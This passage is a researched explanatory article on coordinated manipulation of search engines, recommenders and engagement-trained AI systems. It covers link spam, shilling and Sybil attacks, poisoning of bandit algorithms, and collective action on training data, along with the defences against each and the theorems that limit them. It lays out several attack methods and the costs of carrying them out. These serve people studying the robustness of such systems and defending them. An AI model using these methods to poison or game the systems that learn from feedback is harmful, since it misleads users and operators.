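# Coordinated user manipulation of search, recommender and AI systems that learn from engagement

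## How ranking systems learn from users, and how users manipulate them

Search engines, recommender systems and social media feeds select what to show people partly based on what other people have done. Users link to pages, rate products, vote on posts, click on results, and watch videos to the end or give up on them. An engagement signal is a trace of this behavior that a system uses as evidence that an item is good or relevant. These signals are informative on the whole, and no staff of editors could rank billions of pages and posts without them. But anyone who can supply the signals can also push an item up or down. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which set out the link-based ranking behind Google, already listed "pages engineered to manipulate search engine ranking functions" among the troubles of search engines.

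Coordinated manipulation occurs when an organised group, or one party posing as many, supplies engagement signals to change what a system shows to others. Clicking on cooking videos to get more of them doesn't count, because the user is only tuning their own feed. The systems open to manipulation are learners, meaning deployed systems whose rankings or answers change with engagement signals. Some AI assistants are learners because developers train them partly on users' ratings of their answers, and some assistants quote what users post online. How far the long record of manipulated rankings applies to assistants depends on how system and user influence each other.

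### The feedback loop

A ranking system scores every item and shows each visitor the highest-scoring ones. The visitor reacts to some and ignores the rest. The system logs the reactions and uses them to update the scores, which determine what the next visitors see.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) states this formally for recommenders. A score R(u, i, t) estimates how well item i suits user u at time t. The system shows the user the k items with the highest scores, the user chooses from that list or finds something independently, and the system is then retrained on these choices. The cut-off at k matters a good deal for manipulation because the system doesn't show items that fall just below it, so a small increase in such an item's score can be enough to get it shown.

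The main feed of the social network X follows the same steps. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a model that uses a user's past engagement to predict the probability of fifteen actions for each candidate post, including a like, a reply, a click, a pause to read, a block and a report. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so the more likely they are, the lower the post's score.

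Turning users' reactions into scores involves a lot of guesswork. The speaker's notes in Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), an internal talk that became a court exhibit, call it "really tricky". If a searcher clicks on three results, all three were probably bad, because a good one would have ended the search. Google's engineers start with a small set of results whose quality they know from ratings, look at how users behave around the good and bad ones, and use the correlation to estimate the quality of everything else. Manipulators therefore need to produce the behaviour that correlates with good results.

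### What signals cost to give and to fake

Links take more work to give than any other signal, because the giver needs a web page and a reason to edit it. PageRank also weighs them unequally. Each page divides its rank evenly among its outgoing links, and a page's rank is the sum of what it receives from the pages linking to it, plus a small allotment from a separate source. One link from a famous home page can therefore outweigh many from obscure ones. In the basic version every page gets the same allotment, so a forger can raise a target's rank by creating many pages that link to it. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* acknowledged that a simple program could create huge numbers of pages. It was less concerned about bought links on important sites, at least for versions of the ranking centred on a trusted page, and judged the practice "well under control since it costs money". That judgement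 overestimated how much the expense would deter manipulation. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a memo from the Google search litigation, Nayak recalls advertisers who built large websites of useless content to collect search traffic, at a time when one of Google's quality signals relied on counts of links. Google had to develop new signals in response.

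Ratings and votes take a keystroke but usually require an account, so the price of a fake one starts with the price of an account, which is low. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reported in December 2025 that the text-message verification needed for a new account cost on average $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. The price varied more by country than by platform, averaging $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, and $0.10 in the United Kingdom.

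Clicks and viewing time are by-products of using a service, which makes them by far the most plentiful signal and the cheapest to fake. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the market in fake accounts, cites 2022 prices at which €10 bought 200 comments, 10,000 likes or 90,000 views. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that €10 bought 156,000 views on X in 2025. Buying these signals does not necessarily change a ranking, since a platform may discount signals it distrusts. Google evidently distrusts raw clicks. Nayak told an expert on a call that the company avoids simply predicting them because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for what serves users.

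### Collaborative filtering

Many recommenders score the same item differently for different people. The classic technique is collaborative filtering, which recommends to each user what similar users liked. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built *GroupLens*, an early system for Usenet, the network of discussion groups that preceded web forums. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers, the system computed a correlation between −1 and 1 from the articles both had rated. It then predicted a reader's score for a new article from everyone else's ratings, weighted by those correlations.

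In one worked example, a reader named Ken has agreed perfectly with Meg in past ratings (+1) and tended to disagree with Lee, while his ratings show no correlation with Nan's (0). Meg then rates a new article high and Lee rates it low. Both ratings raise Ken's predicted score, since Lee's dislike is weak evidence that Ken will like the article. Nan, who partly agreed with Lee in the past, gets a lower predicted score of 3.75 from the same two ratings.

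The same arithmetic can be used to attack such a system. A fake reader who copies Ken's past ratings has a correlation of +1 with him, so its rating of the next article counts as much as Meg's when the system predicts Ken's. Inserting fake profiles like this is called a shilling attack. Readers who want good predictions have a reason to rate honestly, as Resnick and colleagues expected, because dishonest ratings get them bad predictions in return. An account that exists only to promote an article lacks this incentive because it doesn't need the predictions.

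### Recomputing a score and retraining a model

The word "learn" covers two different processes. In the first, the system reruns a fixed formula on new data. PageRank's original implementation trained no model, but recalculated the ranks of 75 million addresses from the link graph in about five hours. GroupLens also used a fixed formula to recalculate its correlations. Early link analysis, and much of the later record of search manipulation, concerns systems that learn only in this sense.

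A current example is Navboost, the Google component that records how often searchers click on each page for each query. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* reports that former Google engineer Eric Lehman was asked in court whether Navboost trains on user data. He said that the word "trains" might mislead: "Navboost is not a machine learning system. It's just a big table." The table covers the last 13 months of clicks.

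In the second process, the system adjusts the parameters of a statistical model until its predictions fit the logged behaviour. X's feed model works this way, and so does Google's RankEmbed, which places queries and pages in the same mathematical space and ranks pages by how close they are to the query. Corrupting the data a model learns from is called poisoning, and a shilling attack is one form of it.

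False data can spread further in a trained model than in a table, and it is harder to remove. A false click in a table affects one query and one page and expires after 13 months. An operator who finds it sooner can delete it and recompute. A trained model generalises, so false data about one item may change how the model treats similar items or similar users, and deleting the data has no effect until the next training run. Generalising can also weaken an attack if the false pattern contradicts a lot of other data.

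### Why thin data is the weak point

Suppose a system ranks items by clicks divided by showings. Item A has 1,200 clicks in 10,000 showings, or 12%, and item B has 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. A group wants to use false clicks to move B above A. Each false click also adds a showing, since the clicker has to load the list first, so after x false clicks B's rate is (1,000 + x)/(10,000 + x). That rate passes 12% at the 228th false click. A new item with the same 10% rate, from 10 clicks in 100 showings, passes 12% after 3 false clicks.

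In general, an item with n showings and click rate q needs more than n(p − q)/(1 − p) false clicks to overtake a rival with rate p. That number is proportional to n, the amount of evidence the system already has about the item. An operator can raise it by starting every item with an imaginary record, say 100 clicks in 1,000 showings. The new item then needs 23 false clicks to pass A. The defence also slows the rise of good new items that have no false clicks.

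Whether the new item keeps its place after the false clicks stop depends on how much placement affects behaviour. Say the item, now at 13 clicks in 103 showings, gets 1,000 more showings near the top. If genuine users still click 10% of the time, its rate falls to 10.2% and it loses its place. But people click more on whatever is listed first. If the better position lifts the genuine rate to 13%, the item settles at about 13% and stays ahead of A with no further false clicks. The U.S. Department of Justice memo describes this problem in an early Google signal that compared how often a link was shown with how often users clicked it. Position biased the measure, so a ranking built on it would have reinforced itself, and an engineer had to devise a version that corrected for position.

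Users can also exploit places where a trained model has little data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, trained the playlist recommender of the streaming service Deezer on a public set of Spotify playlists and simulated fans who each add one agreed song to a playlist they own. Adding the song at a fixed position had little effect. One strategy that worked was to place it directly after the rarest song in each playlist, because the model has so few training examples of what follows a rare song that a single addition may outweigh them. With well-chosen positions, as few as 60 playlists could raise the song's share of recommendations to up to 25 times its share of the training data. This was a laboratory test with a real model, so it doesn't show what Deezer's own defences would have caught.

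When an item has little data, misleading negative signals are harder to undo than positive ones. Resnick and colleagues observed that if an article's first few ratings are too high, readers will open it and correct them, but if the ratings are too low, the people who would have liked it may never look.

### Types of manipulation

Most cases can be classified by whether the signals come from fake accounts or real people, and by whether the aim is to promote or demote an item.

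| | Promotion | Demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Bought likes and views; invented profiles that praise an item | Invented profiles that give a rival low ratings |
| Real people | Fans who agree to boost a song; Google bombs | Review bombing; organised downvoting or reporting |

In a fake-account attack, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, one party controls many accounts. The size of the attack depends on how much accounts cost, and a platform that identifies the accounts can delete them. In brigading, many real people agree to vote, rate or report in the same way. Its size is limited by how many people can be recruited, and every account involved may have a long and ordinary history. Theorists have proved limits on how well defences can work against either kind of attack.

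Promoting a page can also be a way to attack its subject. In a Google bomb, many pages link to a target with the same words so that it ranks for them. The best-known, "miserable failure", promoted a page to mock its subject, George W. Bush. Whether promotion or demotion takes less effort depends on the scoring rule. In the click example, pushing A below B takes 2,001 false showings without a click, nearly nine times the effort of lifting B. With star ratings, however, a highly rated product is easier to demote than to promote. If it averages 4.5 stars over 100 ratings, a one-star rating moves the average seven times as far as a five-star one. This favours review bombing, a sudden mass of usually negative ratings meant to punish a product or its maker.

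Engagement farming does not fit the table well. It means producing content designed to draw reactions, or buying reactions, because the ranking system rewards them. Buying reactions is ordinary fakery, but content designed to draw them gets reactions from real people who did not coordinate and who sincerely felt the amusement or anger that made them reply. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's model learned to treat posts with many likes and replies as interesting to others, and that populist and right-wing actors draw a disproportionate share of such reactions with insults and disinformation. Whether or not it is right about who benefits, deleting fake accounts would not stop this kind of farming, because the reactions come from real accounts and the system treats reactions as recommendations.

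### Manipulation or opinion

Organised users may also mean what they say. In 2017 Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, responded to waves of negative reviews that players had posted against particular games. Its engineer Alden Kroll wrote, in a post quoted by GamesBeat, that the players "are fulfilling the goal of user reviews", since they were telling others why not to buy. Valve also looked at what happened to the scores afterwards. According to GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*, it concluded that where a game's score never fully recovered, the problem players had complained about had also spoiled the game for later buyers, whose own reviews reflected it. A lasting drop also fits the explanation that the developer Megan Fox gave in PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts*: an older game attracts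 too few new reviews to outweigh the wave of negative ones.

By 2019, Valve defined review bombs partly by their purpose. According to GameRevolution, its definition was a large number of reviews posted in a short time and "aimed at lowering the Review Score of a game". Valve would remove a review bomb from the score only if it judged the subject to be off-topic.

The same ambiguity appears in recent research from the users' perspective, on algorithmic collective action. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes this as agents coordinating "to influence or manipulate a learning algorithm". *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) presents such coordination as a way for people to promote their own interests and hold developers accountable, since one person's data is too small a share to matter. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner describe their playlist strategy as "not necessarily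 being adversarial". Each fan makes one edit to a genuine playlist of their own, and recommendations of other songs change little.

It is still manipulation in the sense of signals supplied in order to change what others see, but that definition depends on the user's purpose. One test is whether the user would have given the same signal if no system were learning from it. A fan who adds a song to her playlist because she likes it would have. If she puts it after the rarest track in the playlist on a group's instructions, she may like the song just as much, but she chose the position to influence the algorithm. The platform's data contain only the playlist, so her reason has to be inferred.

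## What theory says about fake votes and coordinated minorities

### Telling one person from many

A vote count means little unless different accounts belong to different people. Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that a computer on a network can't, in practice, check this about strangers unless a trusted authority vouches for them. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or share work without a central server, but his argument applies to any system that counts accounts.

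In his model, entities (people or machines) send messages into a common network, and the messages don't show which entity sent them. The recipient sees only identities, such as cryptographic keys, which any entity can create freely. To establish that two identities belong to two entities, the recipient must set a task that one entity couldn't do alone. For example, it could send every identity a different puzzle that takes a computer one minute to solve, and require all the answers within that minute.

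Douceur proved that such tests can still admit fake identities. The puzzle can't be harder than the weakest honest participant can manage, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's computing power can pass as a hundred participants. The recipient also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, an attacker with one computer can get any number of identities accepted by solving the puzzles one after another.

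Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a new identity needs q vouchers, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use those to vouch for any number of others. Unless the honest members all run their tests at the same time, even an attacker with the weakest computer can present a different identity to each group of q members. In a network of 1,000 honest members with q = 10, that gives the attacker 100 identities.

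A social platform's central operator could act as the authority, but only if it can ensure that each entity gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method of doing so. Platforms mostly rely on the resource tests whose limits he proved. For example, one worker can open many accounts by solving picture puzzles one after another. Phone verification is a stronger test in countries such as Japan, where buyers of SIM cards must show identification.

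### Reputations that fake accounts can't raise

If a platform can't keep fake accounts out, it can try to give their votes no weight. Many systems compute each account's reputation from who endorses, follows or links to whom. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that in a large class of these systems, known as symmetric reputation functions, someone can gain by opening fake accounts unless the function gives everybody the same score. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman describes symmetric functions as those whose scores don't change when the accounts are relabelled, so only the pattern of links matters.

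A network of four people is enough to see why. Ben and Cal endorse Ann, who has the top score, and nobody endorses Dan. Dan then opens three accounts and has two of them endorse the third:

```
Ben   →  Ann   ←  Cal
Dan1  →  Dan3  ←  Dan2
```

The two clusters are identical, so a function that uses only the pattern of links has to give Dan3 the same score as Ann. The trick also works in a bigger network, but Dan needs more accounts because he has to copy everyone. The basic version of PageRank is symmetric because every page starts with the same amount of rank.

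A system can resist fake accounts by computing reputation from a particular user's point of view. Suppose Eve trusts Ann with 5 units, and Ann trusts Dan with 2. Define an account's reputation with Eve as the largest amount of trust that can flow from her to it along the links, with no link carrying more than its number of units. Dan opens a thousand accounts that trust him and one another without limit. None of them can score above 2, because all the trust that reaches them must pass through the link from Ann to Dan. Cheng and Friedman describe a general family of such reputation measures, based on paths and flows, and give conditions under which they resist fake accounts.

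If such scores are used to weigh votes and each of Dan's thousand accounts votes with a weight of 2, Dan has 2,000 votes. To prevent this, the system has to send trust to all the voters at once, so that Dan's accounts share the 2 units between them.

PageRank centred on a trusted page is asymmetric because it ranks other pages from that page's point of view. A page can still inflate its own rank by linking only to a fake page that links straight back, which returns some of the rank it passes on. If each page passes on 85% of its rank, this loop raises the page's rank to 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6 times what it would be if none of that rank came back.

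These results also assume a fixed network in which honest people rarely endorse fake accounts. On social platforms, people follow strangers back, and every such link gives trust another path to the attacker. Platforms also publish lists and averages that are the same for every visitor, so the operator has to choose whose point of view they reflect by deciding whom to trust first.

### Earning influence by being right

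Paul Resnick, who had worked on GroupLens, later developed a defence with Rahul Sami that doesn't need a network of trust. They designed an algorithm called the Influence Limiter in 2007, which gives an account influence only after its ratings have improved other people's recommendations. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe how it works for a target user T:

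1. Raters rate an item one after another. After each rating, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction for T.
2. When T rates the item, the system checks whether each of those moves brought the prediction closer to T's rating or took it further away. It credits or debits the rater by the change in error.
3. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence so that the most harm it could do is its net credit so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

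Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total error it will tolerate from them. Each account can do at most c/n net harm, so n accounts together can do at most c.

Suppose the system predicts the probability that T will like an item, and measures error as the squared difference between that prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if T likes the item and 0 if not. Before anyone rates the item, the prediction is 0.5. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new account has an allowance of 0.01. If it votes for the item, it can move the prediction only to about 0.51, since a larger move would add more than 0.01 to the error if T disliked the item. If T likes it, the account's credit is about 0.01, so its allowance for the next item roughly doubles. After five correct votes in a row, the account can move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, and after eight, from 0.5 to 1.

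An attacker can build credit the same way, but only by improving T's recommendations as much as it will later worsen them. A rater gains the most influence by rating honestly.

However, the guarantee limits net harm across all items, and most manipulators care about only one. A seller can rate a hundred unrelated products honestly, then use all the resulting credit to manipulate the prediction for its own. Even without any credit, the permitted total harm of c = 1 is enough to change one prediction from 0 to 1. Resnick and Sami accepted this because a fixed cap on each item would also have stopped good raters from gaining influence over time.

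The algorithm also depends on T eventually rating the items, and T may never open an item that the attacker has pushed down. Another weakness is that it measures only the immediate effect of a rating. Recommenders usually run well-known formulas, so an attacker can work out how a rating will distort later predictions, and the limiter doesn't count that distortion against the attacker. These weaknesses are specific to this design. Community Notes, the programme in which users of X add context to posts, still uses the general idea of earned influence.

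### The cost to honest newcomers

The limiter treats an honest newcomer like a fake account. In the example, it partly ignored the newcomer's first several votes even though they were right. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, an operator has to cut the starting allowance to a hundredth of its size. Because the allowance roughly doubles with each correct vote, the newcomer then needs about seven more correct votes to catch up. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the information lost from each genuine rater grows no faster than in proportion to log(n/c).

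They proved in 2008 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Any recommender that keeps the harm from n fake accounts below c must, in the worst case, discard information in proportion to log(n/c) from every genuine rater. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. If 1,024 accounts toss a coin for each like or dislike, about one will match T's taste perfectly over ten items. The system can't distinguish an honest rater from that account until the honest rater's record is longer than ten items. The record required grows without limit as the number of possible fake accounts increases, so a recommender that had to withstand an unlimited number would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

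*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, nevertheless presents a defence for recommenders that face a potentially unlimited number of fake identities. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result because it makes an additional assumption about honest users, that a few of them vote on a great many items. Such heavy-tailed activity is typical, but the guarantee depends on it continuing.

Some recommenders also resist manipulation better than others without any added defence. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that nearest-neighbour methods, which include GroupLens, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class they call linear is relatively robust. Roughly, a linear recommender's prediction is a weighted blend of what honest and fake data would each have predicted, and a user's own ratings shift weight away from whichever has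 predicted that user badly. If fake data starts with a share r of the weight, the total extra error over all of a user's ratings, measured on a logarithmic scale, can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)). For r = 10%, the limit is about 0.105 in total, or 0.005 per rating for a user with 20 ratings. This again limits only average error, so an attacker who cares about one item can concentrate most of the damage there.

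### Steering a system that experiments

Most feeds also experiment by showing an item partly to find out how people react. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner has K arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and observes only that arm's reward. On a news site, the arms are articles, pulling an arm means showing that article to a visitor, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

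Regret is what the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If the best arm pays μ* on average, and the arm pulled in round t pays μ(t) on average, the expected regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T × μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

A site that shows an article with a 10% click rate 500 times, when it could have shown one with 12%, has a regret of 10 clicks. With good algorithms, regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. One such algorithm, ε-greedy, pulls the arm with the best average so far, except in a small and shrinking share of rounds when it picks at random. Another, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has pulled less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total.

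In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can take over both algorithms with little total change to the rewards. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulls and the resulting reward, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. To promote a bad arm (the target), the attacker leaves its rewards alone. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. The learner then mistakes the target for the best arm and pulls the others only to explore, which a good algorithm does about log T times in T rounds. The attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, so the total change also grows with log T.

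In a simulation with two arms, where the better one's average reward was 0.1 higher, ε-greedy pulled the worse arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds without the attack and 9,994 times with it. Under attack, UCB pulled the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds. A thousandfold increase in rounds, from 10,000 to 10 million, multiplies their logarithm by only 1.75. Raising the target's own rewards would take far more manipulation, because the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round.

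This attacker is more like an intruder inside a company's data pipeline than a crowd of users. Users can add visits of their own, but they can't change other people's clicks or see what other visitors were shown. Jun and colleagues also let the attacker lower a reward by any amount, while a reward based on clicks can't go below zero.

If two articles have genuine click rates of 12% and 10%, and fake visitors always click on the weaker one and never on the stronger, the weaker article comes out ahead once fake visitors make up more than 0.02/1.02 of the traffic, or just under 2%. The attacker has to keep up that share for as long as genuine visitors keep coming, or about 196,000 fake visits in 10 million. The share is low, but the number of fake visits needed grows in proportion to total traffic, not to its logarithm.

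### Learners built for false rewards

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) wrote *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* with click fraud in mind. In one of their examples, a bot repeatedly searches for a term that brings up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks, to make the advertisement seem unappealing. Their attacker can falsify rewards in every round and knows the probability that the learner will pull each arm, but must act before the learner randomly picks one. The total corruption, C, is found by taking the largest change the attacker made to any arm's reward in each round and adding these up over all rounds.

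Standard algorithms do badly even against this weaker attacker. One of them pulls all the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average is clearly behind. An attacker who falsifies the first few results, on the order of log T of them, can make it drop the best arm.

The remedy is to run several versions of the algorithm side by side and assign each round to one of them at random. A version that gets one round in a thousand receives only about one of every 1,000 false rewards. It learns slowly, so faster versions make the early decisions, but they must also drop any arm it drops. Regret then grows in proportion to C, and the method works without C being known in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data can't avoid this proportional growth.

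Later work reduced the damage and extended the method. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents an algorithm whose loss from corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) covers learners that use features of each user or item, as recommenders do. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) adapts Thompson sampling, another popular algorithm. In its simulated attacks, with five arms and 5,000 rounds, the regret of ordinary algorithms rose rapidly, while that of the robust versions grew slowly after the first few steps.

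These results are compatible with those of Jun and colleagues because the two attackers move at different times. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) quantified the effect of this timing in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Choosing at random protects a learner only if the attacker has to commit before seeing the choice. For attackers who see it first, they restate an earlier theorem that if an algorithm has regret R on clean data, some attack with a budget of about R can ruin it. So the better an algorithm performs without an attacker, the smaller the budget needed to ruin it. When their own robust algorithm isn't given the attacker's budget, an attacker who sees the choice first can ruin it over T rounds with a budget on the order of √T, compared with T for an attacker who moves first. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds those budgets are about a thousand and a million.

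A learner can do better if it is given the budget. A budget of C can shift the average of an arm with N pulls by at most C/N, so the learner widens its margin of error by that much before it drops an arm. New items have few pulls and therefore need the widest margins. Real operators don't know the budget, and they can't assume, as nearly all of this work does, that an item's true appeal stays constant. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that becomes less attractive during construction next door, which counts as corruption in their model, just as fake reviews from a competitor do. A learner that resists false surges will also respond slowly to genuine ones.

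Low regret also doesn't stop an attacker from promoting a particular item. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), an attacker can make any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero choose a target arm in nearly every round, with tampering that becomes negligible per round. This holds even for algorithms designed to handle rewards chosen by an opponent. The paper leaves open how to defend against an attacker who wants to promote one arm and doesn't care about the learner's total loss.

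### Ranked lists and attackers who adapt

Search engines and feeds show lists, and a click on one item also affects others. In a common model, people read from the top and click on the first result that satisfies them. A false click on the third result therefore counts for that result and against the two above it. If a bot searches and leaves without clicking, that counts against every result on the page.

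Fake visitors see the list before they decide what to click. This gives them the same advantage as the stronger attacker in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but only during their own visits. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar situation. At each step the learner receives one data point, which is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. The attacker can watch the whole learning process and choose each poisoned point accordingly, as long as it is plausible enough to fall within a permitted range.

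The simplest case is a running average. If honest ratings average 3 stars and 5% of ratings come from attackers who always give 5, the average settles near 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.1. Timing can't raise that long-run figure, because 5 stars is the most an attacker can give. Timing does matter in more complicated learners. Bose and colleagues treat the attacker's choices as a planning problem and compute a certificate, which is a proven limit on what any strategy can achieve on average over the long run. An operator can choose settings that lower this limit but also reduce accuracy somewhat on clean data.

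They could compute certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the models behind a modern feed or a chatbot trained on user feedback. The assumption that attackers supply a fixed share ε of the data is a bigger obstacle. Attackers may supply 5% of a platform's ratings overall but 90% of those on a newly released product. At 90%, the same average settles at 4.8 stars.

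### What a small group of real users can do

The attackers discussed so far are outsiders whom the operator would like to exclude. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked what genuine users can achieve by agreeing to change their own data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that one motive for such research is to help gig workers improve their conditions, for example by raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

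In the model, a collective makes up a share α of the population. Its members' altered data follows a distribution P*, and everyone else's follows a base distribution P₀. The platform trains on the mixture αP* + (1 − α)P₀. In the basic strategy, members plant a signal in their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pair it with the label they want the platform to learn. The collective's success, S, is the probability that the trained model assigns this label to a new case with the signal.

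Two more quantities determine how well this works. The first is ξ, the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. The other, Δ, measures how far the wanted label trails the most common label in that ordinary data. It is at most 1. For a learner that gives every input its most common label, the guarantee is

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ.

This follows from counting. On a platform with a million users, a collective of 1,000 has α = 0.1%. If one ordinary user in 100,000 carries the signal, the platform has about 10 ordinary examples of it and 1,000 from the collective. Even if all ten have a different label, the collective outvotes them. The formula also covers signals that vary from case to case, where the collective may win on some versions and lose on others.

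Real learners don't follow the data perfectly. Suppose that a learner is sure to choose the leading label only when its lead is greater than δ, and may choose wrongly when the lead is smaller. The same counting then gives

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [(Δ + δ)/(1 − δ)] × ξ.

For a collective of 0.1%, with Δ at its worst value of 1, the guaranteed success is:

| Ordinary users who already carry the signal | Perfect learner | Learner that may miss leads of up to 10 points |
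|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | no guarantee |

The rarity of the signal matters far more here than the quality of the learner. The fans in the Deezer experiment also relied on rarity, placing their song after the rarest track in each playlist. Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on a language model that inferred freelancers' skills from tens of thousands of résumés, and concluded that collectives of "exceedingly small fractional size" can exert significant control over a platform's algorithm.

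This control is limited, though, because the guarantee covers only inputs that carry the signal, which almost nobody outside the collective uses. Members can get the platform to treat them differently, but the guarantee doesn't extend to what other people see. It also assumes that members know the base data well enough to pick a rare signal, that they all follow instructions, and that the platform trains on whatever it receives. An operator that looks for unusual characters shared by a thousand résumés could remove them.

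### Imperfect and competing groups

Work since 2025 has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members of a collective can pool their data to find an effective strategy and estimate its chances of success in advance. Larger platforms may therefore be more vulnerable, because the same share of a larger population is a larger group with more data to base its estimates on.

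Poor coordination can make a collective much less effective. In experiments in *Sync or Sink* (2025), heavy noise in how members carried out the plan cut success in some scenarios from 100% to just under 60%. A campaign that spreads by word of mouth probably has more noise than the basic model allows for, because instructions change as people repeat them.

Several groups may also act on one platform at once. In the analysis of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), a collective gains weight when other groups attach the same label to the same inputs and loses weight when they attach a different one. A collective therefore needs to know what the others are doing, but it usually won't. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) provides guarantees each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes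 and strategies, and confirms that these guarantees hold for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

The platform can also change how it trains its model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. The limit is strictest for individuals and loosens as a group grows, so a large enough collective can still affect the model.

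### How both kinds of theorem can be true

Counting examples also gives a limit on what a collective can do to everyone else. To change the label of an ordinary input, the collective has to supply enough examples of that input to overtake the leading label, and it controls only a share α of the data. If the leading label is ahead by at least g, a collective facing a perfect learner that treats each input separately can change the outcome for less than α/[(1 − α)g] of ordinary cases. For α = 0.1% and a lead of 50 points, the limit is about 0.2% of ordinary cases, even though the same thousand people are guaranteed 99% success with a rare signal. The formula doesn't cover models that generalise between inputs, which may spread the change further or resist it.

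Most of the optimistic theorems limit a total like this one. The influence limiter caps the net error over all items, and robust bandits cap the total regret. Most of the pessimistic theorems let the attacker choose what to target. A platform can stay within a limit on the total and still have attackers change every result that a particular group cares about, since 0.2% of searches could include every search for one local candidate. Close contests are also much easier to change. With a lead of 2 points instead of 50, attackers can change up to 5% of cases instead of 0.2%.

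All of these limits depend on how much of the data the attacker controls, so it matters whether each account belongs to a different person. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a thousand people who agree on a goal. At ten cents for a verified account, one person could buy the same share of a million-user platform for $100 and avoid the imperfect coordination that weakens real groups. An operator can respond by making accounts more expensive or giving new ones less influence. Neither helps against a thousand long-standing users who are expressing their real views. Their records give no more reason for distrust than anyone else's, and a rule that discounted them for agreeing with one another would also discount ordinary majorities.

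## Simulated attacks on recommender systems

Theorems about manipulation describe simplified learners. To see how practical recommenders respond to fake accounts, researchers build their own copies and attack those. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Train a recommender on a public dataset of ratings or purchases, and record how often it recommends a chosen item, called the target.
2. Invent user profiles and add them to the data.
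3. Retrain the recommender.
4. Count the target's recommendations to real users again.

Each fake profile gives the target the top rating to promote it, and rates other items, called filler items, to resemble a real user's profile. Attack size is the number of fake profiles, usually expressed as a percentage of the number of real users. Most studies report a hit ratio, which is the share of real users whose top 10 or 20 recommendations include the target.

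### Early attack designs

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) used about a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by Lam and Riedl's research group. It compared the user-based collaborative filtering of GroupLens with an item-based form, which predicts a person's rating from that person's ratings of similar items. The item-based form treats two items as similar if people tend to rate them alike.

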